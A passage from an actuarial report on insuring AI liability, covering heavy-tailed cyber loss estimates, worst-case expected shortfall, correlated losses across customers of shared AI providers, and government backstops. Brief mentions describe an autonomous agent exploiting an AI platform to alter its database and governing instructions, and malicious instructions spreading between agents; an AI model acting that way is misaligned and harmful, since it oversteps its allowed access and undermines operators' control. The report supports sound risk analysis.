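| Ambiguity set | Smallest radius that includes the catastrophe | Worst-case expected shortfall at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
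| Any φ-divergence ball around a list of past losses | None | – |
| Kullback–Leibler ball around the power law with γ = 2 | 0.0006 | Infinite |
| Chi-squared ball around the same power law | 0.1 | Infinite |
| Wasserstein ball of order 1 around it | $10 million | $1.63 billion |
| Wasserstein ball of order 2 around it | $1 billion | $10.6 billion |

The order-1 ball gives the correct expected shortfall only because its radius, $10 million, equals the probability of the catastrophe multiplied by its size. An insurer could justify that radius only if it already knew that product. Measuring the sampling error in its ordinary losses could produce the same figure only by coincidence, because those losses contain no information about the catastrophe. With a radius of $100,000, the ball would allow a $100 billion loss only once in a million years.

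### Estimates of the tail index for cyber losses

If an AI loss has no cap, expected shortfall is finite only when the tail index is above 1. Records of AI losses are too sparse to show whether it is, so the closest evidence comes from data breaches and other cyber losses.

Researchers have measured cyber losses in several ways. The first estimate, in *Heavy-Tailed Distribution of Cyber-Risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2008), used the number of personal identities lost in each event. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette, 2019) counted the records exposed in US breaches and looked separately at those caused by hackers. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (Malavasi, Peters and colleagues, 2021) used dollar losses from Advisen's commercial database. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (Dacorogna, Debbabi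 and Kratz, 2022) analysed the damage that victims reported to the French Gendarmerie. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) reviews further estimates, including one by Eling and Wirfs from a database of operational losses.

| Study | Data | Tail index |
|---|---|---|
| Maillart and Sornette | Identities lost per event | 0.7 ± 0.1 |
| Wheatley and colleagues | 1,713 US breaches of more than 10,000 records, 2005–2017 | For hacks, fell from 0.6–0.7 to 0.3–0.4 |
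| Eling and Wirfs, cited by Chen and Wang | 1,579 cyber incidents | 0.6–0.7 |
| Malavasi and colleagues | 3,792 events with known dollar losses, 2008–2020 | Mostly below 0.5 |
| Dacorogna and colleagues | More than 200,000 records of complaints | About 1.24 |
| Henderson and colleagues | More than 150 events with several victims, 2020–2024 | 0.74 |

Five of the six point to an infinite mean. *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy* (2015) calculates that, with an index of 0.7, the largest breach should be about 0.43 times as large as all the others combined. For an insurer with such losses, a single event could raise the total by almost half, however long the insurer's record.

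### Disputes over the cyber tail

Three of the estimates are for numbers of people, records or victims instead of money, and the cost of a breach grows more slowly than its size. If cost grows like the number of records to the power c, the tail index of the cost is the index of the records divided by c. Wheatley and colleagues cite two estimates of c, 0.76 for moderate breaches and 0.3 for data that include larger ones. With an index of 0.35 for hacked records, the first gives a cost index of 0.46 and the second gives 1.17. The mean cost of the same breaches is therefore infinite under the first estimate and finite under the second, and the true value of c is uncertain.

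The dollar figures have different problems. Fewer than 3 per cent of Advisen's 132,126 events had both a known loss and the company details that Malavasi and colleagues needed. Some very low estimates of the tail index are also based on more than the tail. *Cyber Loss Model Risk Translates to Premium Mispricing and Risk Sensitivity* (Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2022) reports an index of about 0.11 for finance and insurance, estimated from all losses down to the smallest on record, $10. With that index, a loss ten times as large would be only about a fifth rarer, which is hard to believe for losses of hundreds of millions of dollars.

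Peters and colleagues also doubt the largest recorded losses, which are often rounded and may include court awards that the defendant never pays in full. They re-estimated the index after removing the top few losses, a method called trimming. In two of the five business sectors, the index rose above 1, and the premium for an example policy fell by up to 86 per cent in one and 93 per cent in the other. In the other three sectors, the tail stayed heavy in most estimates, but the largest premium reductions exceeded 99 per cent. Trimming makes sense if the removed losses are errors, but it discards the best evidence about catastrophes if they are real.

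Dacorogna and colleagues believe their finite mean confirms that cyber risk meets a necessary condition for insurability. But the Gendarmerie mainly serves rural areas and the outskirts of towns, where victims are often individuals and small firms. A database with few large companies will contain few enormous losses, so the finite mean is probably better evidence about small policyholders than about a multinational.

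The data also fit distributions that imply opposite answers. Wheatley and colleagues found that a lognormal distribution and a power law with a maximum size fitted hacks equally well, and both have finite means. Henderson and colleagues also could not rule out a lognormal. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) notes more generally that infinite-mean models can fit a data set better, but nobody can be certain that such a model produced it.

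Chen and Wang accept that the world contains a finite amount of money, which would make every mean loss finite, but they defend infinite-mean models because these often describe the observed losses better. If an insurer cuts off the tail at some maximum loss, the mean becomes finite but depends on the maximum the insurer chose. With an index of 0.7, raising the maximum from $10 billion to $100 billion roughly doubles the expected loss, and raising it to $1 trillion roughly doubles it again.

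### How far the cyber evidence carries over

Cyber losses are the best guide to losses from AI-assisted hacking, which are cyber losses caused with a new tool. But the index for hacks fell by almost half in about a decade, and what attackers can do with AI is changing faster than that. There is no good reason to expect the same index for losses from injuries, discrimination or bad professional advice.

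An insurer should not start by assuming that losses have a finite mean. The mean is infinite when the tail index is below 1, and Chen and Wang list index estimates of 0.6 to 0.7 for nuclear accidents and 0.7 to 1.2 for banks' operational losses. Six of the eight banking business lines had an estimate below 1, though only two significantly so. Heavy tails seem common where a single failure can spread through a large system, as is likely with AI.

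The dispute has a moderate effect on the price of a policy with a limit. The policy priced earlier, which covers losses from $10 million to $60 million, would cost $4.4 million with Henderson and colleagues' index of 0.74 and $2.9 million with the French index of 1.24.

A separate risk of catastrophe also matters less when ordinary losses have a heavy tail. If the invented developer's ordinary losses had a tail index of 0.74 instead of 2, they would exceed $100 billion about once in 1,700 years, and adding another 1 in 10,000 chance would change little. The separate risk matters most when ordinary losses appear to have a lighter tail, but insurers also have the least reason to look for it then.

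### Harm and payable liability

A liability insurer pays what its policyholder owes, which may be far less than the harm. Claimants generally have to prove that the developer's fault caused their loss. That is fairly easy when an airline's chatbot misquotes a fare, but much harder when a criminal has combined the output of several models with other tools, and a court may decide that the criminal's act was the real cause.

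If large harms are harder to trace to a defendant, liability has a lighter tail than harm. Suppose harm has tail index γ, and the chance that a harm of size x leads to a successful claim is proportional to x^(−a). Liability then has tail index γ + a. With γ = 0.9 and a = 0.3, the average harm is infinite but the average liability is finite. Liability could instead have the heavier tail over the range that most policies cover, because few people sue over a $500 loss, while law firms compete to represent the victims of a large one.

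The defendant's wealth sets a firmer limit. Lawyers call a company *judgment-proof* if its assets could not cover what it might owe. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, explains that such a company has less reason to take care because it does not bear losses beyond its assets. If the invented developer could pay at most $20 billion, the $100 billion catastrophe would add $2 million to its expected payments instead of $10 million, and about $200 million to expected shortfall instead of $1 billion. A policy limit reduces the insurer's share much further. With a $50 million limit, the catastrophe adds at most $500,000 to the policy's expected shortfall.

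On this view, an award that nobody will pay should be trimmed from an estimate of what insurers owe, but not from an estimate of harm, because the harm behind it still happened.

Much of the harm from a catastrophe would never become a claim. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout and colleagues estimate that an AI disaster with about $100 billion in direct damage could cost the US economy several trillion dollars over five years if it led insurers to withdraw cover, businesses to stop adopting AI and investors to pull out. A developer with $20 billion could pay for a fifth of the direct damage, which would be at most about 1 per cent of the total cost.

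Trout and colleagues note that no institution can insure against human extinction, though insuring related risks might help to control them. The liability that can be paid rises with harm, levels off when the defendant runs out of money, and drops to zero if nobody is left to claim. A premium based on liability leaves out the very worst outcomes, so a low premium is not evidence that they are unlikely.

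### Scenarios in place of extrapolation

An insurer can list specific catastrophes and estimate the probability and cost of each, instead of extending a curve from smaller losses. Malavasi and colleagues note that banking rules once required banks to use this kind of scenario analysis, alongside loss data, in their own models of operational risk. They also cite a proposal to rely on experts' worst cases for rare, severe security breaches, since past losses are a poor guide when technology keeps changing.

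Scenarios suit losses with separate causes. An engineer can estimate what a week without electricity would cost a region even if it has never happened there, and an underwriter can check which policies would pay. The estimates still vary a lot. Henderson and colleagues report that early studies of extreme cyber scenarios put the damage at 0.2 to 2 per cent of GDP, partly because they had no common method. A later study applied a single method to six scenarios and found losses from $0.7 billion to $35 billion. Some of that spread arises because the scenarios describe different events. A more serious weakness is that a list of scenarios leaves out events that nobody compiling it imagined.

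Near misses can supply some of the missing evidence. Wheatley and colleagues recommend *precursor analysis*, a method from nuclear safety that estimates how likely a near miss was to become an accident. In 2011, the tsunami that caused the disaster at Fukushima Daiichi also hit a second nuclear plant, Fukushima Daini, which happened to keep one external power line and so avoided a complete blackout. A database of large financial losses would leave out many such events, although they show how close a system came to failing.

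AI has near misses too. Trout and colleagues describe one in which an autonomous agent exploited a flaw in an internal AI platform used by more than 40,000 people at the consulting firm McKinsey. Within two hours, the agent could read and change the platform's database, including the instructions that governed the AI.

Suppose an insurer learns of 20 serious near misses a year, and that each would have become a catastrophe only if four more safeguards had failed. If each safeguard fails one time in ten, independently of the others, a near miss becomes a catastrophe one time in 10,000, which implies one catastrophe every 500 years. If two of the safeguards share a flaw and always fail together, the implied rate rises to one every 50 years. The insurer has no catastrophes to count, but it can count near misses and test each safeguard. It must still rely largely on judgement to decide whether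 the safeguards would fail together.

### How much experts disagree

Someone must still put a probability on each scenario, and published opinions about AI differ widely. In September 2026, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* reported that an Anthropic researcher had put the odds of human extinction from AI at more than 10 per cent. Others put them well below 1 per cent. Such figures are hard to use in pricing, partly because extinction would produce no claims. The period also matters, because a 10 per cent chance is about 1 per cent a year if spread evenly over ten years, but about 0.1 per cent a year over a century.

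An insurer needs probabilities for disasters that leave someone able to pay claims and someone able to make them, and these probabilities may be just as uncertain. Suppose three experts agree that the hypothetical developer could cause a $100 billion catastrophe but disagree about how likely it is.

| Yearly probability | Added expected loss | Total expected shortfall at β = 0.01 | Chance that a century passes without one |
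|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $100 million | $10.6 billion | 90% |
| 1 in 10,000 | $10 million | $1.63 billion | 99% |
| 1 in 100,000 | $1 million | $0.73 billion | 99.9% |

Experience will not settle the disagreement soon. Ten years without a catastrophe would lower the odds in favour of the most worried expert over the least worried by only about 1 per cent. Insurers and a government report differed about fiftyfold on the chance of a serious nuclear reactor accident, and it took decades of operation to show which estimate was closer.

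The insurer must also choose how to combine the experts' three probabilities. Their ordinary average is about 1 in 2,700, which adds $3.7 billion to expected shortfall. Their geometric average, which treats a tenfold difference the same in either direction, is 1 in 10,000 and adds $1 billion. The worst case uses the highest of the three, so the result depends on which experts the insurer asked.

Scenarios are still better than extrapolation where the causes differ, because they state the disputed probability explicitly. An insurer can fit a power law to losses that plausibly share a cause, add scenarios for those that do not, and calculate expected shortfall for several scenario probabilities. For this developer, ordinary losses contribute about $0.6 billion to expected shortfall in every row of the table, and the rest depends on a probability that the insurer cannot check against any record.

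## Losses that strike many policyholders at once

A policy limit caps what an insurer pays one customer, even after a $100 billion catastrophe, but many customers can claim at once. If a flaw in one AI model causes harm at a thousand businesses, an insurer that covers all of them could owe the full limit on a thousand policies. This risk is called accumulation. Leung and colleagues cite Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who thinks insurers could absorb a very large loss from one customer but cannot readily price an AI provider's mistake that harms many customers at once.

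### A portfolio of one hundred policies

Suppose an insurer sells 100 policies, each with a $50 million limit and a 2 per cent annual chance of a full-limit loss. It pays an average of two claims a year, or $100 million, whether or not the claims are connected, but its expected shortfall depends heavily on whether they are.

If the claims are independent, seven or more occur in 0.4 per cent of years. The worst 1 per cent of years consists of those years and some with six claims, and they average 6.5 claims. Expected shortfall at β = 0.01 is therefore about $330 million. If one cause triggers all the claims, the insurer pays nothing in 98 per cent of years and $5 billion in the other 2 per cent, so expected shortfall is $5 billion.

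Most real portfolios probably lie between these extremes. In the next table, a shared cause makes every policyholder claim at once, and independent claims make up the rest of each policy's 2 per cent. The premium is the expected loss plus a 10 per cent return on capital, as before.

| Yearly chance of the shared cause | Expected shortfall of the portfolio | Premium per policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | $326 million | $1.2 million |
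| 1 in 10,000 | $372 million | $1.3 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $790 million | $1.7 million |
| 1 in 200 | $2.65 billion | $3.6 million |
| 1 in 100 or more | $5 billion | $5.9 million |

A shared cause of claims with a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring each year more than doubles expected shortfall, even though the correlation between any two policies' claims is only about 0.05. The insurer would struggle to detect it, because there is a 98 per cent chance that it would not occur in twenty years, and claims from those years would then look independent.

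Lower limits help only if the insurer doesn't make up for them by selling more policies. With 1,000 policies of $5 million each and independent claims, the expected shortfall is about $160 million, half the earlier figure. A cause that triggers every policy still costs the insurer $5 billion.

### When the dependence is unknown

An insurer may know each policy's loss distribution fairly well and have no idea how the losses are connected. The worst case is then easy to calculate. Because expected shortfall is subadditive, the figure for the portfolio can never exceed the sum of the figures for the policies. It equals that sum if all the policies have their worst years together, as they do when every loss rises with a single common factor. The highest expected shortfall over all possible forms of dependence is therefore

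ES₁ + ES₂ + … + ESₙ.

In the example, each policy has a claim in more than 1 per cent of years, so its expected shortfall is the full $50 million, and the expected shortfalls of all the policies sum to $5 billion.

The rule also applies when the insurer is unsure about each policy's tail. If each policy has its own ambiguity set and any dependence between policies is possible, the worst case for the portfolio is the sum of the policies' worst cases. The insurer therefore gets no credit for diversification and must price each policy as it would on its own.

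Portfolios with the same sum can have different worst losses. Suppose each policy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a full-limit loss, so that its expected shortfall is $5 million and the sum is $500 million. If a single cause hits all 100 policies, the insurer loses $5 billion once in a thousand years on average. If ten causes each hit a different ten policies, and no two occur in the same year, it loses $500 million once a century on average. Expected shortfall at β = 0.01 is $500 million in both cases, but at β = 0.001 it is $5 billion in the first and $500 million in the second. An insurer worried about its own survival should also check the smaller β.

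### What partial knowledge saves

Assuming that nothing is known about the dependence between policyholders' losses is too pessimistic for most portfolios. A model flaw that produces defamatory text may do no harm to a business that uses the same model to sort invoices. Even modest knowledge of this kind can greatly lower the worst-case expected shortfall.

For example, suppose the insurer knows that the claims on any two policies are uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition than independence. The standard deviation of the portfolio's loss is then $70 million. Given the mean and standard deviation, expected shortfall is at most $100 million plus 9.95 times $70 million, or about $800 million. If the claims on each pair of policies instead have a correlation of 0.1, the bound is $2.4 billion.

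Knowing which AI provider each policyholder uses also helps. Suppose 40 policyholders rely on one provider, 30 on a second and 30 on a third, and the providers fail independently. Even if a provider's failure triggers the policy of everyone who relies on it, expected shortfall is about $2.2 billion instead of $5 billion. This reduction disappears if all three providers depend on something that can fail.

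An insurer could also build a joint model of all 100 policies and draw an ambiguity set around it. Deo proves that a φ-divergence ball around the joint model gives the same worst case as a ball of the same radius around the distribution of the total loss, so the calculation gets no harder as the insurer adds policies. But if the joint model treats claims as independent, the probability of 100 claims in one year is about 10^(−170), and a chi-squared ball would need a radius of about 10^164 to raise that to 1 in 1,000. The insurer therefore has to include shared causes in the nominal model if it wants this kind of ball to test them.

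Statisticians can also estimate from data how often extremes coincide. As Lam, Liu and Zhang (2021) explain in *Orthounimodal Distributionally Robust Optimization*, the methods for doing so assume that the largest losses of several kinds approach a known family of joint distributions, which holds under technical conditions. In this family, a *tail dependence function* describes the extent to which extremes occur together. If each of 100 policies has a small chance ε of an extreme loss, this function determines the chance that at least one policy has such a loss. That chance lies between ε, if the extremes always coincide, and 100ε, if no two ever do.

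No finite list of parameters describes every possible tail dependence function, so analysts usually choose a simple formula, which may be wrong. The technical conditions also concern the part of the distribution that nobody has observed. Instead of choosing a formula, Lam and colleagues assume that the joint density never rises as any one loss moves away from its most common value. They then take the worst case over all distributions that fit this assumption. Their method works for only two kinds of loss at a time, far fewer than the 100 policies considered here. A shared model failure could also break the assumption, because it can make many large losses together more likely than many medium-sized ones.

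### When pooling makes matters worse

Insurance normally works because the average loss in a large pool of independent losses with a finite mean settles near the expected loss. When the tail index is 1 or below, the expected loss is not finite, and Chen and Wang warn that intuitions from ordinary insurance can then reverse.

Suppose 100 companies with independent, uncapped losses agree to share them equally, and that P(X > x) = C × x^(−γ) for each company. Each company's share exceeds a very large amount x mainly when one of the 100 losses exceeds 100x. The chance of that is about

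100 × C × (100x)^(−γ) = 100^(1−γ) × C × x^(−γ).

So pooling multiplies each company's chance of paying more than x by 100^(1−γ). That chance falls by a factor of 100 if γ = 2, but more than triples if γ = 0.74, which is Henderson and colleagues' estimate for cyber events.

That calculation is an approximation for very large losses. Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2022), in *An unexpected stochastic dominance*, prove that for Pareto losses with an infinite mean, pooling raises the chance of paying more than any given amount above the smallest possible loss. Sharing makes each payment smaller but more frequent, and for tails this heavy the higher frequency matters more. They show the same result when the losses come from separate events or from a single event.

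Two losses with γ = 0.5 have an exact solution, which *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance* (2025) dates to 2002. If the smallest loss is $1 million, VaR at β = 0.01 is $10 billion for one company alone and about $20 billion for each of two companies that share their losses. Expected shortfall is infinite in both cases, so it can't be used to compare them.

A policy limit caps the insurer's payment, which gives the payment a finite mean. Chen, Embrechts and Wang show that pooling losses with a finite mean cannot be worse at every level. *Diversification for infinite-mean Pareto models without risk aversion* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) extends the finding that pooling is worse to Pareto losses with an upper bound, where it can hold only over part of the range.

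That part is small for the invented portfolio. If each of n losses is capped at M, one loss at the cap is enough to bring the average to M/n. The cap therefore doesn't affect whether the average exceeds a smaller amount, and pooling is still harmful below M/n. With 100 policies and $50 million limits, M/n is $500,000, equivalent to one full-limit claim in total. Above that, pooling can reduce risk again. An insurer with low limits and independent claims therefore has little to fear from an infinite mean, but much more from a shared cause.

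### How many businesses share a provider

Many policyholders could plausibly suffer losses from the same cause because a few companies supply most of the technology. Trout and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for over 80 per cent of the enterprise market for foundation models, the general-purpose models that other firms build products on. Amazon, Microsoft and Google provide about 60 per cent of the cloud computing that AI agents run on.

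A flaw at a smaller supplier can also expose many policyholders at once. Researchers found a vulnerability that affected every customer of Salesforce's Agentforce, a service for building AI agents, and could have exposed their sales records. Trout and colleagues note that security researchers discovered most documented flaws of this kind before attackers exploited them. Researchers have also demonstrated malicious instructions that spread from one agent to another, but none has yet caused a major loss.

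A provider's market share overstates how often policyholders would fail together, because each provider offers several model families with different weaknesses and most application developers keep a backup from another provider. Backups work well when a model stops responding, but they help less when it keeps running and gives plausible wrong answers, because the developer doesn't know to switch. These failures are also more likely to produce liability claims, since third parties may rely on the wrong answers for weeks.

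A model can also become unavailable without any fault in it. Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum describe one such case in *AI Catastrophe Risk*, a report from the risk-modelling firm CyberCube. Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026 and withdrew it three days later under pressure from the US government. It returned on 1 July with new safeguards. All the businesses that depended on the model lost access at the same time. Laux and colleagues do not estimate what this cost.

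A court ruling can cause losses on many policies at once, even when the policyholders use no technology in common. If an appeal court widens the liability of everyone who deploys AI, claims that looked weak become strong across the whole portfolio. Insuring customers of many different providers would give no protection against such a ruling. Trout and colleagues point out that unexpected changes in legal doctrine helped bring the US market for general liability insurance close to collapse in the 1980s.

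### What past software failures cost insurers

Software and cloud failures have already caused losses for many policyholders at once. In 2017 the NotPetya malware spread from an update to Ukrainian accounting software and caused about $10 billion of damage worldwide. Property Claim Services, which tracks insured catastrophe losses, put the insured losses at more than $3 billion, about 90 per cent of them under policies that insurers had not written with cyber attacks in mind.

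In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Parametrix, which monitors cloud services, estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the largest US companies and expected cyber insurance to cover 10 to 20 per cent, or roughly $0.5 billion to $1.1 billion. CyberCube initially estimated that an Amazon cloud outage in October 2025 caused insured losses of $38 million to $581 million.

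None of these events made every exposed policy pay its full limit. Many cyber policies cover lost income only after a waiting period of several hours, and engineers restored most systems within days. On this evidence, a brief outage at an AI provider would be expensive but manageable for the insurance market.

The record is less reassuring about liability, because most of the insured losses from the CrowdStrike and Amazon failures were the policyholders' own lost income and repair costs, which stop growing once the systems are back. A model that gives dangerous advice could injure people at many businesses before anyone connects the cases, and the claims could continue for years. NotPetya may be the closest precedent because most of its insured cost arose under policies that insurers had not designed for cyber attacks. AI is in a similar position. Trout and colleagues report that, as of March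 2026, over 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI agents lay in silent cover.

### Limits and exclusions for shared events

Insurers currently control accumulation mainly by setting low policy limits and excluding large failures at AI providers. Trout and colleagues call both tools blunt but effective.

The usual aggregate limit caps what one policyholder can collect in a year, but it doesn't stop 100 policyholders from each collecting the full amount. An insurer could write a shared limit into all its AI policies, for example $1 billion for all claims arising from the same provider failure. If all 100 policyholders in the hypothetical portfolio suffered full-limit losses, each would receive $10 million instead of $50 million. The shared limit would protect the insurer if courts upheld the wording, but it would leave policyholders short of cover in an event they could do little to prevent,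 and they could not tell in advance how much cover they had.

Leung and colleagues found no public product that covers accumulation across policyholders, and they predict that special limits and exclusions for provider failures will be among the first responses. They consider Munich Re's aiSure a partial control because it sets a limit for each performance guarantee, charges by volume of use and requires regular reports. The reports could reveal a cluster of failures early, but they would not stop one provider from causing all of them.

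An exclusion for provider failures is hard to enforce when a customer's agent makes a costly mistake, because the insurer has to show that the underlying model was at fault and not the customer's settings. Trout and colleagues say this is often impossible without proper technical logs. Since an insurer generally has to prove that an exclusion applies, it may have to pay if logs are missing. The exclusion will probably hold for a well-documented outage but not for subtle errors, which are more likely to lead to liability claims.

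### What counts as one event

Insurance and reinsurance contracts often set limits and deductibles for each event, so who pays can depend on how the contract defines an event. Suppose a reinsurer agrees to pay the part of each event's losses above $500 million, and a flawed model leads to 100 claims of $50 million each. If the claims count as one event, the insurer pays $500 million and the reinsurer pays $4.5 billion. If each claim counts as a separate event, none exceeds $500 million, and the insurer pays the whole $5 billion.

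Disputes of this kind have involved billions of dollars. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers and the leaseholder of the World Trade Center disputed whether the destruction of the Twin Towers was one event or two. Property contracts often group storm damage by place and by a fixed period, such as 72 hours. Neither test suits a model flaw, which can affect customers on several continents over many months. Insurance Business' *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* also reports concern that such failures lack clear boundaries in place and time.

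Trout and colleagues suggest that the contract name the factor connecting the losses, for instance by stating whether similar false answers that stem from one bad dataset count as a single loss. That would settle some disputes, but it may be impossible to trace a false answer to a particular dataset, and model versions with different names can have the same flaw. A definition based on something observable, such as the provider's own notice of a faulty release, would be easier to apply but would leave out flaws the provider never announces.

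### Caps for each model provider

An insurer can limit how much cover it sells to customers of any one provider, much as a property insurer limits how many houses it covers on one stretch of coast. Suppose it wants no more than $500 million of limits exposed to each of the three largest providers. That allows ten policies per provider, or 30 across the three. If 80 per cent of its customers use those three, it can sell only about 37 policies instead of 100.

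A cap like this depends on the insurer knowing what its customers use. Laux and colleagues explain that an outside scan can show that a company uses Claude, Anthropic's model, but cannot easily show what the company uses it for. Questionnaires go out of date quickly. Backup providers also complicate the count, because a customer with two providers is exposed to both, and a failure at one sends extra traffic to the other. Customers of different providers may also share a cloud service or a software tool. Trout and colleagues say nobody systematically tracks these dependencies.

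Reinsurance passes this problem on to the reinsurer. If a reinsurer covers ten insurers, all ten may have filled their caps with customers of the same providers. The reinsurer would have to add up their exposures, which requires the insurers to record them in the same way. CSIS proposes a federal backstop for correlated losses too large for this market.

### Disaster scenarios

Lloyd's of London requires its syndicates to estimate what they would lose in a set of specified disasters, called *realistic disaster scenarios*. The method suits losses that strike many policyholders at once because the insurer doesn't need to know how likely the disaster is. For example, an insurer might assume that a provider used by 40 of its 100 policyholders releases a faulty update, and that a quarter of those 40 face full-limit claims. It would pay ten claims, or $500 million, and can check whether it has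 that much capital. If half of the 40 faced such claims, it would pay $1 billion.

The least certain part of the estimate is the fraction of policyholders that would claim. A hurricane modeller can estimate damage from wind speed and building type, using records of earlier storms. Leung and colleagues note that an AI model's failure has no obvious comparable severity scale. The insurer would have to ask what the 40 policyholders use the model for, whether people check its output, and how soon anyone would notice the fault.

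Trout and colleagues want each AI scenario to define the event, estimate the largest probable loss and the losses expected once in 100 or 250 years, and trace how the damage spreads from one business to another. They say risk modellers should start this work, since safety researchers do not currently model failures across many agents. By their own figure for silent cover, an insurer that tested only its specialist AI policies could leave out most of its exposure, which lies in the cyber, professional and general liability policies it has already sold.

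## Where private cover ends

An insurer that can't hold enough capital for its worst case has to lower its limits, share the risk, exclude some causes of loss or turn business away. Sharing works well for a single large policy but less well for the invented portfolio of 100 policies, which would cost $5 billion if one faulty model triggered all of them. An insurer with $1 billion to commit could keep a fifth of that risk and look for four others to take $1 billion each. But if those four have sold similar policies to customers of the same AI provider, their own large losses would come in the same year, so exchanging risks with them adds no capital. Once no insurer has more capital to commit, the remaining loss falls on the policyholders, the people they harmed or the government.

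Trout and colleagues treat *insurability*, meaning how feasible it is for insurers to cover a risk, as a matter of degree. It depends partly on how much risk an insurer is willing to take, so two insurers can reasonably disagree about how insurable a risk is.

### Six tests of insurability

The usual checklist for judging whether a risk is insurable comes from Baruch Berliner, a Swiss Re actuary, who published it in 1982. Leung and colleagues condense it to six criteria and apply them to the failure of an AI model that many businesses use.

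| Criterion | Does a shared model failure meet it? | What worst-case expected shortfall can add |
|---|---|---|
| Losses occur at random | Yes | Nothing |
| Insurers can assess probability and severity | Partly | The range of prices that the uncertainty implies |
| Losses are independent | No | The capital needed if they are not |
| The maximum loss has a bound | No | A warning, when the result is infinite |
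| Both sides can accept the premium | No | A price to compare with what customers will pay |
| No deliberate acts or moral hazard | Yes | Very little |

The calculation is most useful for the fifth criterion. Leung and colleagues argue that a premium high enough for the largest correlated loss would exceed what customers would plausibly pay. Whether that is true depends on how likely the shared failure is. In the invented portfolio, the premium per policy ranged from $1.2 million to $5.9 million depending on that likelihood. If customers will pay $2 million, the insurer can afford to cover the shared cause only if it expects the failure less than about once in 600 years. The calculation cannot show whether that estimate is right, but it gives underwriters a specific claim to debate.

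Leung and colleagues call the maximum loss unbounded under the fourth criterion because the number of businesses using these models keeps growing. This is a fair description of the whole market, but a single insurer can never owe more than the total of the limits it has sold. Whether an insurer meets the criterion therefore depends on whether it tracks that total.

The calculation largely leaves out randomness and moral hazard, because an ambiguity set describes policyholders' losses, not how people react to the cover. Trout and colleagues cite research finding that ransomware insurance made ransomware more profitable for criminals. An insurer could allow for such reactions by adding distributions with more frequent claims, but it would have to guess how much more frequent. Leung and colleagues consider moral hazard a minor problem here because customers do not control the provider's model,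 but that reasoning does not apply to a policy sold to the provider, which does control it.

The Geneva Association's 2025 assessment was harsher. According to CSIS, the association tested generative AI against nine criteria and found that it clearly violated three and comfortably met only one. Two of the violated criteria concern the maximum possible loss and the insurer's lack of information about how customers use AI. CSIS names the third as loss frequency in one place and average loss in another. Leung and colleagues, however, find that ordinary hallucination, where a model states something false, meets all six of their criteria. The assessments conflict less than they seem to, because Leung and colleagues considered only one kind of failure, with a policy limit, while the Geneva Association assessed generative AI as a whole.

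### How much private insurers could pay

Trout and colleagues estimate that an AI catastrophe costing in the low tens of billions of dollars would strain private insurers without exceeding their capacity. As a rule of thumb, they class anything above $50 billion as a *societal-scale* risk, which conventional private markets can barely insure.

These thresholds are judgements about a market that does not yet exist. Capacity, as CSIS explains, is the capital insurers and reinsurers are willing to commit to one kind of risk, which may be a small part of what they own. Capacity for large companies' property insurance can be several billion dollars for one customer, while the largest limit a specialist insurer advertises for AI is $50 million.

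The attacks of 11 September 2001 provide a rough check on the upper threshold. Trout and colleagues put the direct losses, in 2026 dollars, at $14 billion for lives and $42 billion for property, which is slightly above $50 billion in total. Insurers responded by excluding terrorism from new policies. Banks required this cover for their loans, so construction projects stopped and airlines could not fly until the government intervened. Insurers can therefore stop offering cover after a loss they were able to pay.

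### What AI developers have

OpenAI's reported cover of up to $300 million, which the broker Aon arranged, is the largest known for a frontier developer. Aon's Kevin Kalinich has said that the insurance industry does not yet have enough capacity for AI model providers.

CSIS reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both explored using a *captive*, a subsidiary that a company funds to insure its own risks. A captive can have tax advantages and can buy reinsurance directly. It does not add capacity by itself, because the money in it is the developer's own.

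On 26 October 2026, Anthropic described the limits of private cover in its IPO prospectus. The company warns that one insurer, or even the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe AI incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). It also says that current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage", as quoted in Zeballos-Roig's *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*.

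The warning in Anthropic's prospectus is weak evidence that a catastrophe is likely, because companies list almost every imaginable risk in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves if shareholders sue later. It is better evidence of what insurance is available, since Anthropic knows what cover insurers have offered it. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, adds that the company has given some indemnities with no cap and that its insurance did not fully pay for the $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Insurers may still have paid part of it.

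Anthropic could pay a great deal itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that it has $131 billion on hand, more than 400 times OpenAI's reported cover and enough to pay for the $100 billion catastrophe in the earlier example. But the company has committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power. None of the cash is set aside for victims, and a catastrophe would probably cut off revenue and new investment just as the claims arrived.

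### Nuclear and terrorism schemes

Governments have dealt with similar gaps by letting private insurers pay first and adding other payers above them.

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 split liability for US nuclear accidents, which private insurers would not cover alone at a price utilities could pay. Trout and colleagues describe three layers. Ordinary insurers pay roughly the first $500 million of an accident's cost, and the nuclear industry collectively pays about the next $13 billion. The government is responsible for the rest, although the law only commits Congress to decide what to do once the first two layers run out.

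The second layer is unusual because operators pay into it only after an accident. Split across about a hundred reactors, $13 billion comes to about $130 million per reactor. Another operator's carelessness can therefore cost every operator money, which gives the industry a reason to police its members. If an AI version had only five developers sharing $13 billion, each would owe $2.6 billion, possibly just when an AI disaster had frightened away their customers and investors.

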